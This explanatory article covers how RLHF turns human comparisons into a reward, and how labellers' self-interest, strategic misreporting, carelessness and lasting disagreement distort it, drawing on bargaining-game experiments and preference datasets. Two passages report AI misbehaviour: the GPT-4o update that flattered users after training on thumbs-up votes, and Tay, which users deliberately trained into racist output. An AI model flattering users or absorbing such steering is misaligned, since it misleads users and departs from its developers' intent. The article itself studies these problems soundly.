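# Self-interested and disagreeing human labellers in preference-based AI alignment

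## How human comparisons become one reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it mainly on the language models behind chatbots. Such a model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, which makes it fluent but not helpful or safe. To make it helpful and safe, developers need a measure of how good an answer is. Nobody has written a formula for this, but people can usually pick the better of two answers, and RLHF converts those picks into a score that a training algorithm can maximise.

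A comparison is one labeller's choice between two outputs for the same prompt. Labellers (many papers call them "annotators") are either paid workers or ordinary users. They want different things from AI, and some have reasons to answer carelessly or in their own interest. The standard method nevertheless treats every comparison as a noisy measurement of one underlying score. How much harm this does depends on why a label is inaccurate and whose judgement the score should measure.

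### From a choice to a trained model

Researchers first used this kind of feedback in 2017, on simulated robots and Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail the method that became standard for language models, which was used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers to some 13,000 prompts. The team then trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to imitate those answers.

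For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of four outputs contains six and a ranking of nine contains 36. The team then took a smaller language model and replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the reward. The resulting network is called the reward model. Training adjusts it until the outputs that contractors preferred tend to get higher rewards.

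In the final step, which involved no labellers, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over outputs. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

Labellers therefore never see most of the outputs that the reward model scores during training. The model extrapolates from the comparisons they did make, so a consistent habit in those comparisons can affect answers to prompts that no labeller saw.

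### The Bradley–Terry model

Fitting a reward model requires some assumption about how rewards relate to choices. The usual one goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give it in this form, for a prompt x and two outputs A and B:

P(labeller chooses A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

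Here r(x, A) is the reward of output A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A and B have the same reward, the labeller chooses A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives more than 99%. Economists have long used the same formula, which they call the binary logit model, to describe how people choose between two options.

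The predicted probability that a labeller prefers one output to another depends only on the difference between the two outputs' rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every output for a prompt would change none of these probabilities, so comparisons cannot show whether both outputs are good or both are bad.

The developers then look for the reward function under which the observed choices were most probable. In practice they minimise a loss, averaged over all comparisons:

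loss = average of −log σ(r(x, chosen output) − r(x, rejected output))

With a reward gap of 1, a labeller who chooses the higher-reward output adds 0.31 to the loss, and one who chooses the lower-reward output adds 1.31. If 73 out of 100 labellers choose A over B, the gap that minimises the loss for that pair is log(73/27), which is almost exactly 1.

The policy step needs one more ingredient. A policy that simply maximises the reward will find outputs that the reward model scores too highly by mistake. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, with a weight τ, for moving away from the starting model. (The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.) The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

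new probability of an output ∝ old probability × e^(reward / τ)

Suppose the starting model produces A and B equally often and A's reward is higher by 1. With τ = 1, the trained policy produces A 73% of the time, which matches the split among the labellers. With τ = 0.1, it produces A about 22,000 times for every B. The policy can therefore almost always produce an answer that only a moderate majority of labellers preferred, and developers control the size of this effect when they set τ.

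Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023. It needs no explicit reward model or reinforcement learning. Each output has a log-ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for that output to the starting model's. Rearranging the policy formula shows that the reward gap between two outputs equals τ times the difference between their log-ratios. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that developers can minimise directly on the comparisons.

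### Who does the labelling

Paid workers still do much of the comparing. Anthropic writes in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Developers look for specialists when a judgement requires expertise. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a study of AI-written research reports, used 16 people with at least a master's degree. At least three of them judged each pair of reports, and the majority decided the label.

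Users contribute too, often without thinking of it as labelling. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning. It also states that Anthropic may train on chats when a user presses a feedback button or otherwise allows it, and on employees' use of internal models. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on ChatGPT's answers.

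A growing share of the comparisons comes from AI systems. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic has used since 2023, developers write principles and a model judges outputs against them, replacing people who label outputs as harmful or harmless. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it wrote that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Rewards can also come from rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a good answer. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names rubrics and pairwise preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision in domains where answers can't be checked automatically. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models write the criteria from several assigned roles, without human annotation, and used the resulting scores as a reward. The research-report project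 used both human preferences and rubrics, training a rubric generator on its experts' choices.

It is hard to say how many of the comparisons people still make, and Anthropic's training summary gives no split between human and AI comparisons. Using an AI judge does not settle whose preferences count. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, observes that the preferences then come from the developer's principles or from the data that trained the judge. If the judge was itself trained with RLHF, earlier labellers' choices may still influence its comparisons.

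### One reward plus noise

Fitting one reward function to everybody's comparisons assumes that all labellers share a single reward and that each answer is an independent random draw around it. Liu, Shi and Sun call this homogeneous feedback, meaning that the same probability model applies whoever gives the label.

Different groups of labellers could produce the same result, in which 73 of the 100 chose A. All of them may lean mildly towards A, each choosing it 73% of the time, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Alternatively, 73 people may always choose A and 27 always choose B. It is also possible that 46 people firmly prefer A and the other 54 clicked at random without reading the answers. The fitted gap is about 1 in all three cases, and we can't distinguish them using the pooled counts.

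Developers keep assuming that labellers are interchangeable because it is convenient. It lets them pool all the comparisons anonymously, replace workers who leave, and pay for one opinion per comparison instead of five. Ouyang and colleagues collected only one opinion per comparison for most of their data, to save money. Some evidence also suggests that the assumption does little damage when labellers are similar. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time.

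That is a small drop, but this is a weak test. Most of the labellers were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia whom OpenAI had hired through two vendors, partly for their agreement with its own researchers. If every group contained the same dissenting minority, the models would mispredict that minority's preferences in each group, and the two accuracies would still be close. Most developers do less than this. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most methodology sections gave no figures for agreement between labellers.

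A reward model of this kind takes only a prompt and an output. Anything else that affects a labeller's answer is hidden context, which never reaches the reward model. This includes who the labeller was, what instructions they were given, how long they spent and what they stood to gain. DPO does not help because, as Rawat notes, it replaces the explicit reward with an implicit one and inherits the problem of combining different people's preferences.

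### Self-interest, strategy, carelessness and disagreement

Noise in labels is variation that would not recur if the same labeller answered again. Bias is a systematic gap between what a model learns from the labels and the target the designer has named, so a label can be called biased only relative to that target. Collecting more data of the same kind averages out noise but does not remove bias.

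*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for labellers, each implying a different target. Labellers may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as a representative group whose decisions bind the developer as a small legislature's would. Theoretical work often uses a more mathematical target, the average reward, which is the mean of the labellers' individual reward functions. Economists call this utilitarian social welfare. It needs a common scale for the strength of different people's preferences. The Bradley–Terry model supplies one through the debatable assumption that a person who chooses consistently cares a lot.

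Imagine a prompt that asks whether a city should cap rents, with one output in favour of caps and one against.

A landlord reads both outputs and chooses the one against rent caps, because caps would cost the landlord money. The landlord is truthfully reporting a self-interested preference. The preference is stable, so it isn't noise. It also isn't bias if the target is the average reward of the people in the pool, since that average should include the landlord's interests. It becomes bias if the designers wanted an impartial answer, or if landlords are more common among the labellers than among the people the system will affect.

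In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The company withdrew it within days. The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that such feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. The update combined several changes, so how much the votes contributed is uncertain. There is no sign that users misreported their preferences, and those who tried the model before launch seemed to like it. Although the votes fairly measured what pleased users, they were a biased measure of how well the model followed OpenAI's written guidelines.

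A tenant comparing two outputs may think the one against rent caps is better but choose the one in favour, hoping that the trained model will argue for caps everywhere. This is strategic misreporting, which means giving an answer that differs from the labeller's true preference in order to change how the trained model behaves. It is bias relative to both the average reward and the designers' own judgement. Misreports in opposite directions might cancel, but only by luck. Whether misreporting counts as bias on the authority view is debatable, since legislators vote tactically and their votes still count. In the data, the tenant's answer looks the same as an honest answer from someone who prefers the output in favour of caps.

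If workers paid per comparison click at random without reading, their choices add noise that pulls the fitted gap towards zero without reversing it. For example, if the true gap is 1 and a fifth of all choices are random, the share choosing A falls from 73% to 68%, and the fitted gap falls to 0.78. This matters little to a designer who only wants to know which output is better, but more data won't correct the estimate of the gap's size. Worse, people in a hurry seldom choose at random. If they pick the longer output, or the one on the left, their choices are biased relative to any target on which length or position should not count.

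Finally, two careful people with no stake may still disagree because one gives more weight to tenants' security and the other to the supply of new housing. Each would give the same answer again next week, so their disagreement is heterogeneity, a stable difference between labellers, rather than noise in the strict sense. Coyne allows designers to treat it as statistical noise if labellers only stand in for them, since any departure from the designers' view is then a mistake. If the target is a community's standards, the disagreement is what designers need to measure. Ouyang and colleagues doubted that the average labeller's preference was always the right aim, and suggested giving more weight to members of a minority group when a text mainly affects that group.

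Pooling labellers' comparisons can produce the wrong ranking even when the designer wants the average reward. Suppose two labellers each prefer A by a reward gap of 2, and a third prefers B by a gap of 5. B's average reward is then higher by a third of a point. But if all three answer equally often and truthfully, A wins 59% of the comparisons, and a single fitted reward puts A ahead by 0.36. Collecting more comparisons from the same three people only makes that wrong ranking more certain.

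## What people do when their choices train an AI

That calculation assumed that all three labellers answered truthfully. People may choose differently when they know that a machine will learn from their choices, and two groups of researchers have used bargaining games to test this. The games involve money, so the researchers knew what each choice cost the person who made it and could tell a selfish choice from a generous one.

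In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum such as $10 with a responder. If the responder accepts, both get their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. According to *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability and anger*, responders nearly always accept fair offers and often reject offers of less than 40% of the total. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. Rejecting a low offer costs the proposer more than the responder, so it works as a punishment.

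The dictator game takes away the veto. One player, the dictator, chooses how much each player gets. The other, the receiver, can't retaliate, so any money the dictator gives up is a sign of concern for the receiver or for fairness.

### Turning down money to teach a machine

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, recruited 217 people through the paid-study platform Prolific and analysed the choices of 213. Each played the responder in 24 rounds, with offers between $1 and $6 out of $10. The researchers counted offers of $1 to $3 as unfair. They told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and showed them a webcam icon in every round as a reminder. The other 103 heard nothing about training.

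The people who thought they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers than everyone else (p = 0.01), but accepted fair offers about as often. The paper shows acceptance rates only in charts, but its test statistics imply a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations for unfair offers. By the usual conventions, that is between a small and a medium effect.

This fairness cost participants little. They earned about 85 cents for six minutes' work, plus a bonus of 5% of their winnings from one randomly drawn round. Rejecting a $3 offer therefore cost them 15 cents if the computer drew that round, and just over half a cent on average.

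Participants might also have rejected unfair offers as an investment. The bonus rate in the later session was 15%, so a participant who taught the AI to offer $5 instead of $3 would gain 30 cents in the round that counted. To test this, Treiman and colleagues ran a second experiment with 339 recruits and added a group who knew that the AI would face other people but never them. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations on the same calculation. The researchers found no difference between those training the AI for themselves and those training it for others (p = 0.69). Both training groups also rejected more $4 offers than the control group.

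People will give up a little money to shape an AI even when they can't profit from it. This doesn't quite establish altruism because, as Treiman and colleagues point out, participants may have trained a fair AI for strangers in the hope that strangers were doing the same for them. The instructions also didn't explain how the AI would learn, so participants had to guess whether rejecting a $2 offer would teach it to be fair, to maximise its own winnings, or something else.

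Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found the same shift across five experiments, again whether or not people could benefit from the trained AI. When the researchers invited participants back and told them that their play would not train an AI, those who had trained one earlier still behaved differently. The researchers concluded that the new behaviour had become a habit.

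This persistence makes the behaviour hard to classify. A labeller who misreports strategically should return to honest answers when there is no longer a policy to influence, but these participants didn't. They may have formed a habit, as the researchers think, or the first session may have brought out an existing dislike of unfair offers. Kool leaned towards something like the second explanation in *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a Washington University in St. Louis article about the study. The researchers had not asked participants about their motives, and Kool thought participants might not have been considering future consequences at all.

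Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, separated fairness from profit as motives by changing the AI's role. In the earlier experiments the AI learned to make offers, so rejecting low ones could earn participants more later. In the 2025 experiments it learned to respond to offers that the participants, or other people, would make in a follow-up session. Participants still rejected unfair offers, even though accepting every offer would have earned them more money immediately and taught the AI to accept very low offers.

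The researchers take this as a sign that people training an AI act more on intuition than on deliberation. The result is good evidence that they weren't calculating their own profit, but weaker evidence that they weren't deliberating, because someone who thought hard and decided that an AI should refuse stingy offers would have made the same choices.

### Generosity when an algorithm will copy it

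A dictator game experiment gives a less flattering picture. For *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) recruited students at Goethe University Frankfurt, 161 of whom played the dictator. Both members of each pair first earned the points that the dictator would later divide by doing the same tedious tasks, so neither had a better claim to them.

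Each dictator then made 30 choices between two ways of splitting points. The selfish option always paid the dictator at least as much as the other option. A random forest, a standard algorithm that combines many decision trees, learned from these 30 choices and made a 31st choice on the dictator's behalf. The researchers paid out the algorithm's choice and one of the 30 choices, picked at random, so what the dictators taught the algorithm affected the payouts as much as their own choices did. Participants earned about €13 on average.

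There were five versions of the experiment:

| Version | Whom the algorithm's choices paid | Could the dictator end up with a receiver's payoff? | Selfish choices, all games | Selfish choices, games with a conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The dictator's own pair | No | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| Externality | Own pair and a later pair | No | 71.1% | 68.3% |
| Offspring | Own pair and a later pair, with a share of the later pair's payoffs going back to the first | No | 73.0% | 73.0% |
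| Offspring Switch | As in Offspring | Yes, for the share coming back | 58.7% | 48.4% |
| Switch | The dictator's own pair | Yes, for the algorithm's choice | 63.9% | 58.2% |

In the Externality version, dictators knew that their choices would also help train the algorithm that decided for a later pair of participants. In the Offspring version, the dictator also received half of whatever the algorithm gave the later dictator, and the receiver got half of whatever it gave the later receiver. Neither change made a detectable difference.

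Dictators made fewer selfish choices when they might lose out. In the Offspring Switch version, there was a 50% chance that the shares coming back would be swapped, leaving the dictator with half of the later *receiver's* payoff. Compared with the Offspring version, selfish choices fell by 14 percentage points overall and by almost 25 points in games with a conflict of interest (p < 0.001 for both).

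Some of this is hedging. To estimate how much, Klockmann and colleagues modelled the dictator's satisfaction with a split as

(1 − w) × dictator's payoff + w × receiver's payoff

where w is the weight that the dictator gives to the receiver. They estimated w separately for splits that left the dictator worse off than the receiver and for splits that left the dictator better off. Because of the possible swap, a tenth of a dictator's expected earnings depended on receivers' payoffs, so even a purely selfish dictator would act as if w were 0.1. The estimates rose by more than that. Between the Offspring and Offspring Switch versions, w went from −0.04 to 0.25 when the dictator was worse off and from 0.34 to 0.51 when the dictator was better off.

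The paper concludes that the risk of a swap made dictators take responsibility for later participants. The best test of this is to compare Offspring Switch with Switch, in which a swap was possible but no later pair was involved. A selfish dictator had more reason to hedge in Switch, where a quarter of expected earnings depended on the receiver's payoff. Dictators were nevertheless somewhat less selfish in Offspring Switch, but the difference was borderline (p = 0.08 for all games and 0.04 for those with a conflict) and, after correction for multiple testing, significant at best at the 10% level. The data show fairly clearly that people share more when they may become the receiver, but much less clearly that this risk also makes them care about later participants.

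### One trainer, two trainers or a hundred

Each of those dictators supplied all or half of the data behind any choice the algorithm made. In practice an AI system learns from many people, and each contributes very little. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, used the same game to study what happens as a person's share of the training data shrinks. ("Pivotality" is the extent to which one person's choices decide the outcome.)

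Dictators who were the algorithm's only trainer made the selfish choice 70.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for those who trained it with one other person and 79.2% for those who were one of 100 trainers. In games with a conflict of interest, the figures were 66.0%, 80.1% and 80.3%. Both differences from the sole trainers were statistically significant, but their size is uncertain because each group had only 29 to 34 dictators. In the journal version of the study, *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) add that the resulting algorithms also favoured selfish decisions.

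The reason might be financial, since a person who supplies 1% of the data has almost no influence on what the algorithm will pay them and might take more now to make up for it. To test this, the researchers had another 30 dictators each act as the only trainer of an algorithm that decided for a different pair. These dictators had full control over what the algorithm learned but no financial stake in it. They chose selfishly 70.9% of the time, almost exactly as often as people training an algorithm for themselves.

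Klockmann and colleagues therefore put the increase down to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less obliged to do the right thing when others share the duty. Psychologists have studied it in bystanders, who may each leave it to someone else to help. The experiment didn't measure feelings of responsibility, so this explanation rests mainly on ruling out the financial one. Dictators' beliefs about each other also fit the explanation. Those with at least half of the control over an algorithm were more selfish if they expected other dictators to be selfish. Among those who were one of 100, the link was weaker and not statistically significant, perhaps because sharing control with so many people already gave them an excuse.

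Nearly all of the rise in selfishness came from going from sole trainer to one of two. Going from one of two to one of 100 added very little, though the groups were small enough to hide a moderate difference between those two conditions. Nothing in the data suggests that people's sense of responsibility shrinks in proportion to their share of the training data.

The 34 sole trainers are the same students as the Baseline group in the other dictator study. If they were unusually generous by chance, the effect of sharing the training would look too large. The 70.9% among people who trained an algorithm for a different pair makes that less likely.

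### Fairness from the losing side

These findings seem to conflict. Treiman's responders were fairer when they knew an AI would learn from them, even if only strangers would encounter it. But Klockmann's dictators did not behave differently when they knew an algorithm would decide strangers' pay.

However, the two teams made different comparisons. Treiman and colleagues compared people who were training an AI with people who weren't. Klockmann's dictators were all training an algorithm, even in the Baseline version. If training makes people more generous, that effect is already included in the 70.3%, and the dictator experiments can't reveal it.

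The players were also in different positions. An unfair offer in an ultimatum game hurts the responder, and rejecting it teaches the AI not to treat people in the responder's position that way. The dictator gains from an unfair split, and Klockmann's dictators became fairer when they might end up in the receiver's position. Perhaps people teach an algorithm to be fair when they can picture themselves on the losing side. This would fit both sets of results, but it is a guess made after the fact. Testing it would take an experiment that put people in both positions and included a group who weren't training anything.

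The stakes also differed. Rejecting an unfair offer cost Treiman's participants a fraction of a cent on average, while each split that Klockmann's team paid out was worth several euros. Treiman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people accepted more unfair offers when the stakes were higher, and they doubt whether their own participants would have given up larger sums. They also did not vary how many other people were training the same AI, and responders who knew they were one of 5,000 might not have bothered to reject unfair offers.

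### From games to preference data

Nearly everyone who supplies preference data is one of many contributors. If the 40 or so contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT had contributed equally, each would have supplied about 2.5% of the comparisons. A ChatGPT user who presses thumbs-up supplies a far smaller share. If the dictator-game results carry over, almost all preference data come from people who feel only slightly responsible for the outcome.

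A larger pool would not fix this, because everyone's choices move in the same direction. If the dictators' options had been two outputs for a prompt, and a developer had fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the choices, the sole trainers' 66% would have given a reward gap of 0.66 in favour of the selfish option. The 80% among those who were one of 100 trainers would have given a gap of 1.40, more than twice as large.

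The selfish option is less clear for a labeller. Klockmann's dictators got their money from the selfish choice itself. A landlord who labels outputs for a living gains nothing immediately by choosing the one against rent caps, and as one of thousands of labellers is unlikely to change the model's outputs. The landlord does gain by finishing sooner, and a chatbot user gets a moment's pleasure from a flattering answer. So diffused responsibility may show up mostly as hasty labels and votes for pleasing answers, while political steering may become less tempting as the pool grows. This is speculation, since nobody in any of these experiments compared language model outputs, and deciding which answer is more helpful may not feel like a moral choice.

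Treiman's experiments suggest that the same person may give different data depending on whether they are thinking about training an AI. Paid labellers know that their answers are used for training, but users who press a feedback button may not be thinking about that, which makes them more like the control group. A developer who pools data from both sources could be mixing two versions of people's preferences.

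Whether designers should use the choices people make when they know they are training an AI depends on what the AI is for. Treiman and colleagues describe the shift in behaviour as a problem for AI meant to learn unbiased preferences, and for some purposes it is. An AI negotiator that has to predict which offers people will accept should be trained on the choices of people who aren't trying to teach it, or it will predict too many rejections. But if designers want an AI that proposes splits people would endorse, the choices people make as deliberate teachers may be better training data.

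The dictator experiments also suggest that instructions to labellers could easily fail. Telling labellers in the guidelines that the model will affect other people resembles the Externality version, which changed nothing. Asking them to imagine themselves as the person an answer affects is closer to the versions with a swap. But the dictators faced a real risk of losing money, and imagining such a risk may have much less effect. Klockmann and colleagues recommend making each contributor's responsibility explicit. They would also rather give machines explicit ethical rules, as constitutional AI partly does, than simply aggregate people's choices.

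### Steering outside the laboratory

People have tried to steer deployed systems. In 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations with users. As Treiman and colleagues recount, users deliberately trained it to be racist, sexist and antisemitic, and Microsoft had to close the account within 16 hours. The users had little to gain materially, so this looks more like mischief or malice than self-interest. Tay was also an unusually easy target because it learned from strangers in public as it talked to them. A company that collects comparisons before training on them has a chance to inspect them first.

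One of the researchers behind the ultimatum experiments described a milder case to Government Technology. She deliberately swipes past some videos, or avoids clicking on them, so that social media algorithms will show her fewer like them. Because her swipes are partly meant to change what she sees later, they are an unreliable record of what interests her now. She has good reason to do this, since her behaviour has a large effect on her own feed and she is the one who watches it. A labeller whose comparisons are pooled with thousands of others has much less reason to do the same, because those comparisons have little effect on the resulting model.

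These two cases show that people will steer a system when it responds to them quickly and visibly. They can't show how common this is, and neither involves paid labellers or comparisons between outputs. GPT-4o's users seem to have voted honestly, so its flattery isn't a third case.

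## Telling careless answers from lasting disagreement

In the rent-cap example, the landlord, the tenant and the worker who clicks without reading can all give a developer the same label. If the developer collects only one label per comparison, there is no sign that anyone would have disagreed. Collecting several shows how common disagreement is, but few developers collect the data needed to find out whether the disagreement will last.

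### How often labellers disagree

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines how much the choice of labellers matters, using MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 comparisons between the outputs of six language models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts labelled each comparison. The two experts gave different labels on half of the comparisons, so Jha's main analysis covers only the 2,885 on which the experts agreed with each other and the crowd workers agreed with each other. On 9.2% of these, the experts and the crowd workers picked opposite winners. On another 14.4%, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner. Jha found much the same in MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, where the benchmark's authors and outside experts picked opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparisons that met the same condition.

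These were probably the easier comparisons, since Jha left out every one that split a pool. But each pool had only two people. If every labeller, expert or not, picked the more popular output 82% of the time, the two pools would still choose opposite winners in about 9% of the comparisons where each pool's members agreed with each other, so the reversals alone don't prove that experts and crowd workers want different things.

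When Jha ranked the six models by win rate, both pools produced the same order, as also happened in MT-Bench. A ranking averages over thousands of comparisons, so a reversal that loses a model one comparison can be offset by a reversal that wins it another. Switching from experts to crowd workers changed the models' win rates by at most 2.8 percentage points, which was usually too little to reorder them. The matching order was still partly luck, because two of the models were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates a 38% chance that they would swap places.

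Larger rankings are less stable because more models fit into the same range of win rates. Jha estimates that changing the pool would move at least one model 28% of the time in a ranking of six, 86% of the time in a ranking of ten and almost always in a ranking of 20. This estimate assumes evenly spaced models, but real rankings tend to be more crowded, which would make them even less stable.

We also can't infer from a stable ranking how the labels would affect reward-model training. A reward model learns from the label on each comparison and has to score individual answers correctly, which is much harder than putting six averages in order. Random reversals would act mainly as noise. But if experts marked down factual errors that crowd workers missed, a reward model trained on the crowd's labels would learn not to penalise those errors, even if both pools ranked the models identically.

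Jha tested AI judges rather than reward models, and only conjectures that reward models are affected in this way. Three open-weight models agreed with the crowd majority 4 to 7 points more often than with the expert majority. Jha first suspected that this gap arose because the experts' labels were noisier. But the most self-consistent judges showed the smallest gap, so Jha withdrew that explanation, and the cause is still unknown.

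### What they disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, a dataset in which three to five people scored each pair of outputs. Labellers disagreed about which output was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and assigned one or more causes to each.

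Length was the most common factor, playing a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and labellers had to choose between an answer of 356 words and one of 53. Formatting mattered in 20% and 32% of cases, and an unclear prompt in 20% and 22%. In one unclear prompt, a user asked the model to pretend to be a database server. One output described what such a server does and the other displayed a command prompt, and both are reasonable readings of the request. Labellers also disagreed about refusals, especially in MultiPref, where 20% of disagreements involved two different ways of refusing. Errors in the outputs contributed to only 14% and 24% of disagreements.

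Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes rather than labellers' mistakes. That is plausible, but they inferred the causes by reading the outputs, without questioning the labellers or asking them to choose again. A disagreement about length could come from a labeller who always prefers short answers or from one who prefers them only when tired.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* offers better evidence that some disagreement is principled, because its researchers also interviewed the people who disagreed. Three psychiatrists attended a 90-minute calibration session and then rated 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. Only about 27% of the variance in their ratings reflected differences between the answers. They disagreed more about answers that might support suicidal thoughts than about answers on attention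 deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

One of the eight scales measured how clearly an answer conveyed the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 out of 5 on this scale, and explained in the interview that only an explicit reminder that the AI was not a professional deserved a high mark. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. An average of their ratings matches neither standard. The study had only three psychiatrists, so it can't show how common such differences are, but it does show that they can persist despite training and shared instructions.

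A stricter rubric might have made the psychiatrists agree, but more agreement isn't always better. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes a study of violence on television whose researchers focused so heavily on agreement between labellers that their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as an action crime series. Kraus and Kroll recommend eliminating disagreement when a question has an observable answer, such as how many times a name appears in a document, but preserving it when labellers have to draw on their own beliefs, such as when deciding whether a remark is sexist.

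### Background and culture

Beliefs vary with background, and several large datasets record who gave each answer. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes more than 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations by deliberately diverse pools of raters. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, the raters' demographics systematically predicted their disagreements. But *DICES Dataset* stated that more work was needed to separate sincerely held beliefs from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items as sources of disagreement.

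For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. Beforehand, participants rated how important various qualities were to them, from 0 to 100. They largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average scores between 86 and 89. Their ratings varied widely on whether an AI should reflect their own values, with an average of 54.

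In PRISM, participants' backgrounds predicted some of the topics they raised, but people of varied backgrounds raised every topic. PRISM can't directly show how much two people disagree about the same answer because, as Jha points out, only one person rated each conversation. A difference between two groups' ratings may come from the topics they chose.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* by giving everyone prompts from the same set. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using samples that matched each country's population on characteristics such as age, gender and education. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and picked a favourite from four answers to each. Some answers reflected traditional or religious values, while others reflected a secular outlook. Likewise,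 some favoured individual self-expression and others economic and physical security.

In every country, substantial numbers of people fell at each end of both scales, so a developer can't use nationality as a substitute for asking individuals. But the spread of scores somewhat exaggerates the lasting differences between people, because each score averages only about seven choices. Even people with identical tendencies would have received different scores.

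The survey also showed that labellers in most preference datasets may seem to agree only because the answers they compare are alike. When the researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models, nearly all the English answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values. A typical set of four answers from one model included a traditional one only 15% of the time. Labellers can't reveal a disagreement about religion if every answer is secular.

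Simply asking a model for four answers that represented diverse values raised the figure from 15% to 60%. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement about the same outputs. They can also use the labellers' identities to fit separate rewards for individuals or groups.

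### What anonymous choices leave open

Suppose many people compare outputs A and B, and 70% choose A. Each person might waver, choosing A 70% of the time, or 70% of people might always prefer A while the other 30% always prefer B. A developer might reasonably ignore the dissenting labels in the first case, but in the second that would mean ignoring what 30% of the labellers want.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices aren't enough to tell careless answers from lasting disagreement. They count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and define m as the average a labeller's choices would have over many repetitions. It is 1 for someone who always picks A, 0 for someone who picks each output half the time, and 0.4 for someone who picks A 70% of the time.

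Write μ for the mean of m across all labellers. The probability that an anonymous label favours A is

P(A) = (1 + μ) / 2

A 70% share for A therefore fixes μ at 0.4. It does not fix how much m varies between labellers, which Saravanan and colleagues call persistent disagreement and write as τ:

τ = variance of m across labellers

If every labeller chooses A 70% of the time, everyone's m is 0.4 and τ is 0. If instead 70% of labellers always choose A and 30% always choose B, τ is 0.7 × (1 − 0.4)² + 0.3 × (−1 − 0.4)², or 0.84. Any τ between 0 and 0.84 is compatible with the same 70% share. Collecting more anonymous labels would make the estimate of that share more precise but would not narrow the range for τ.

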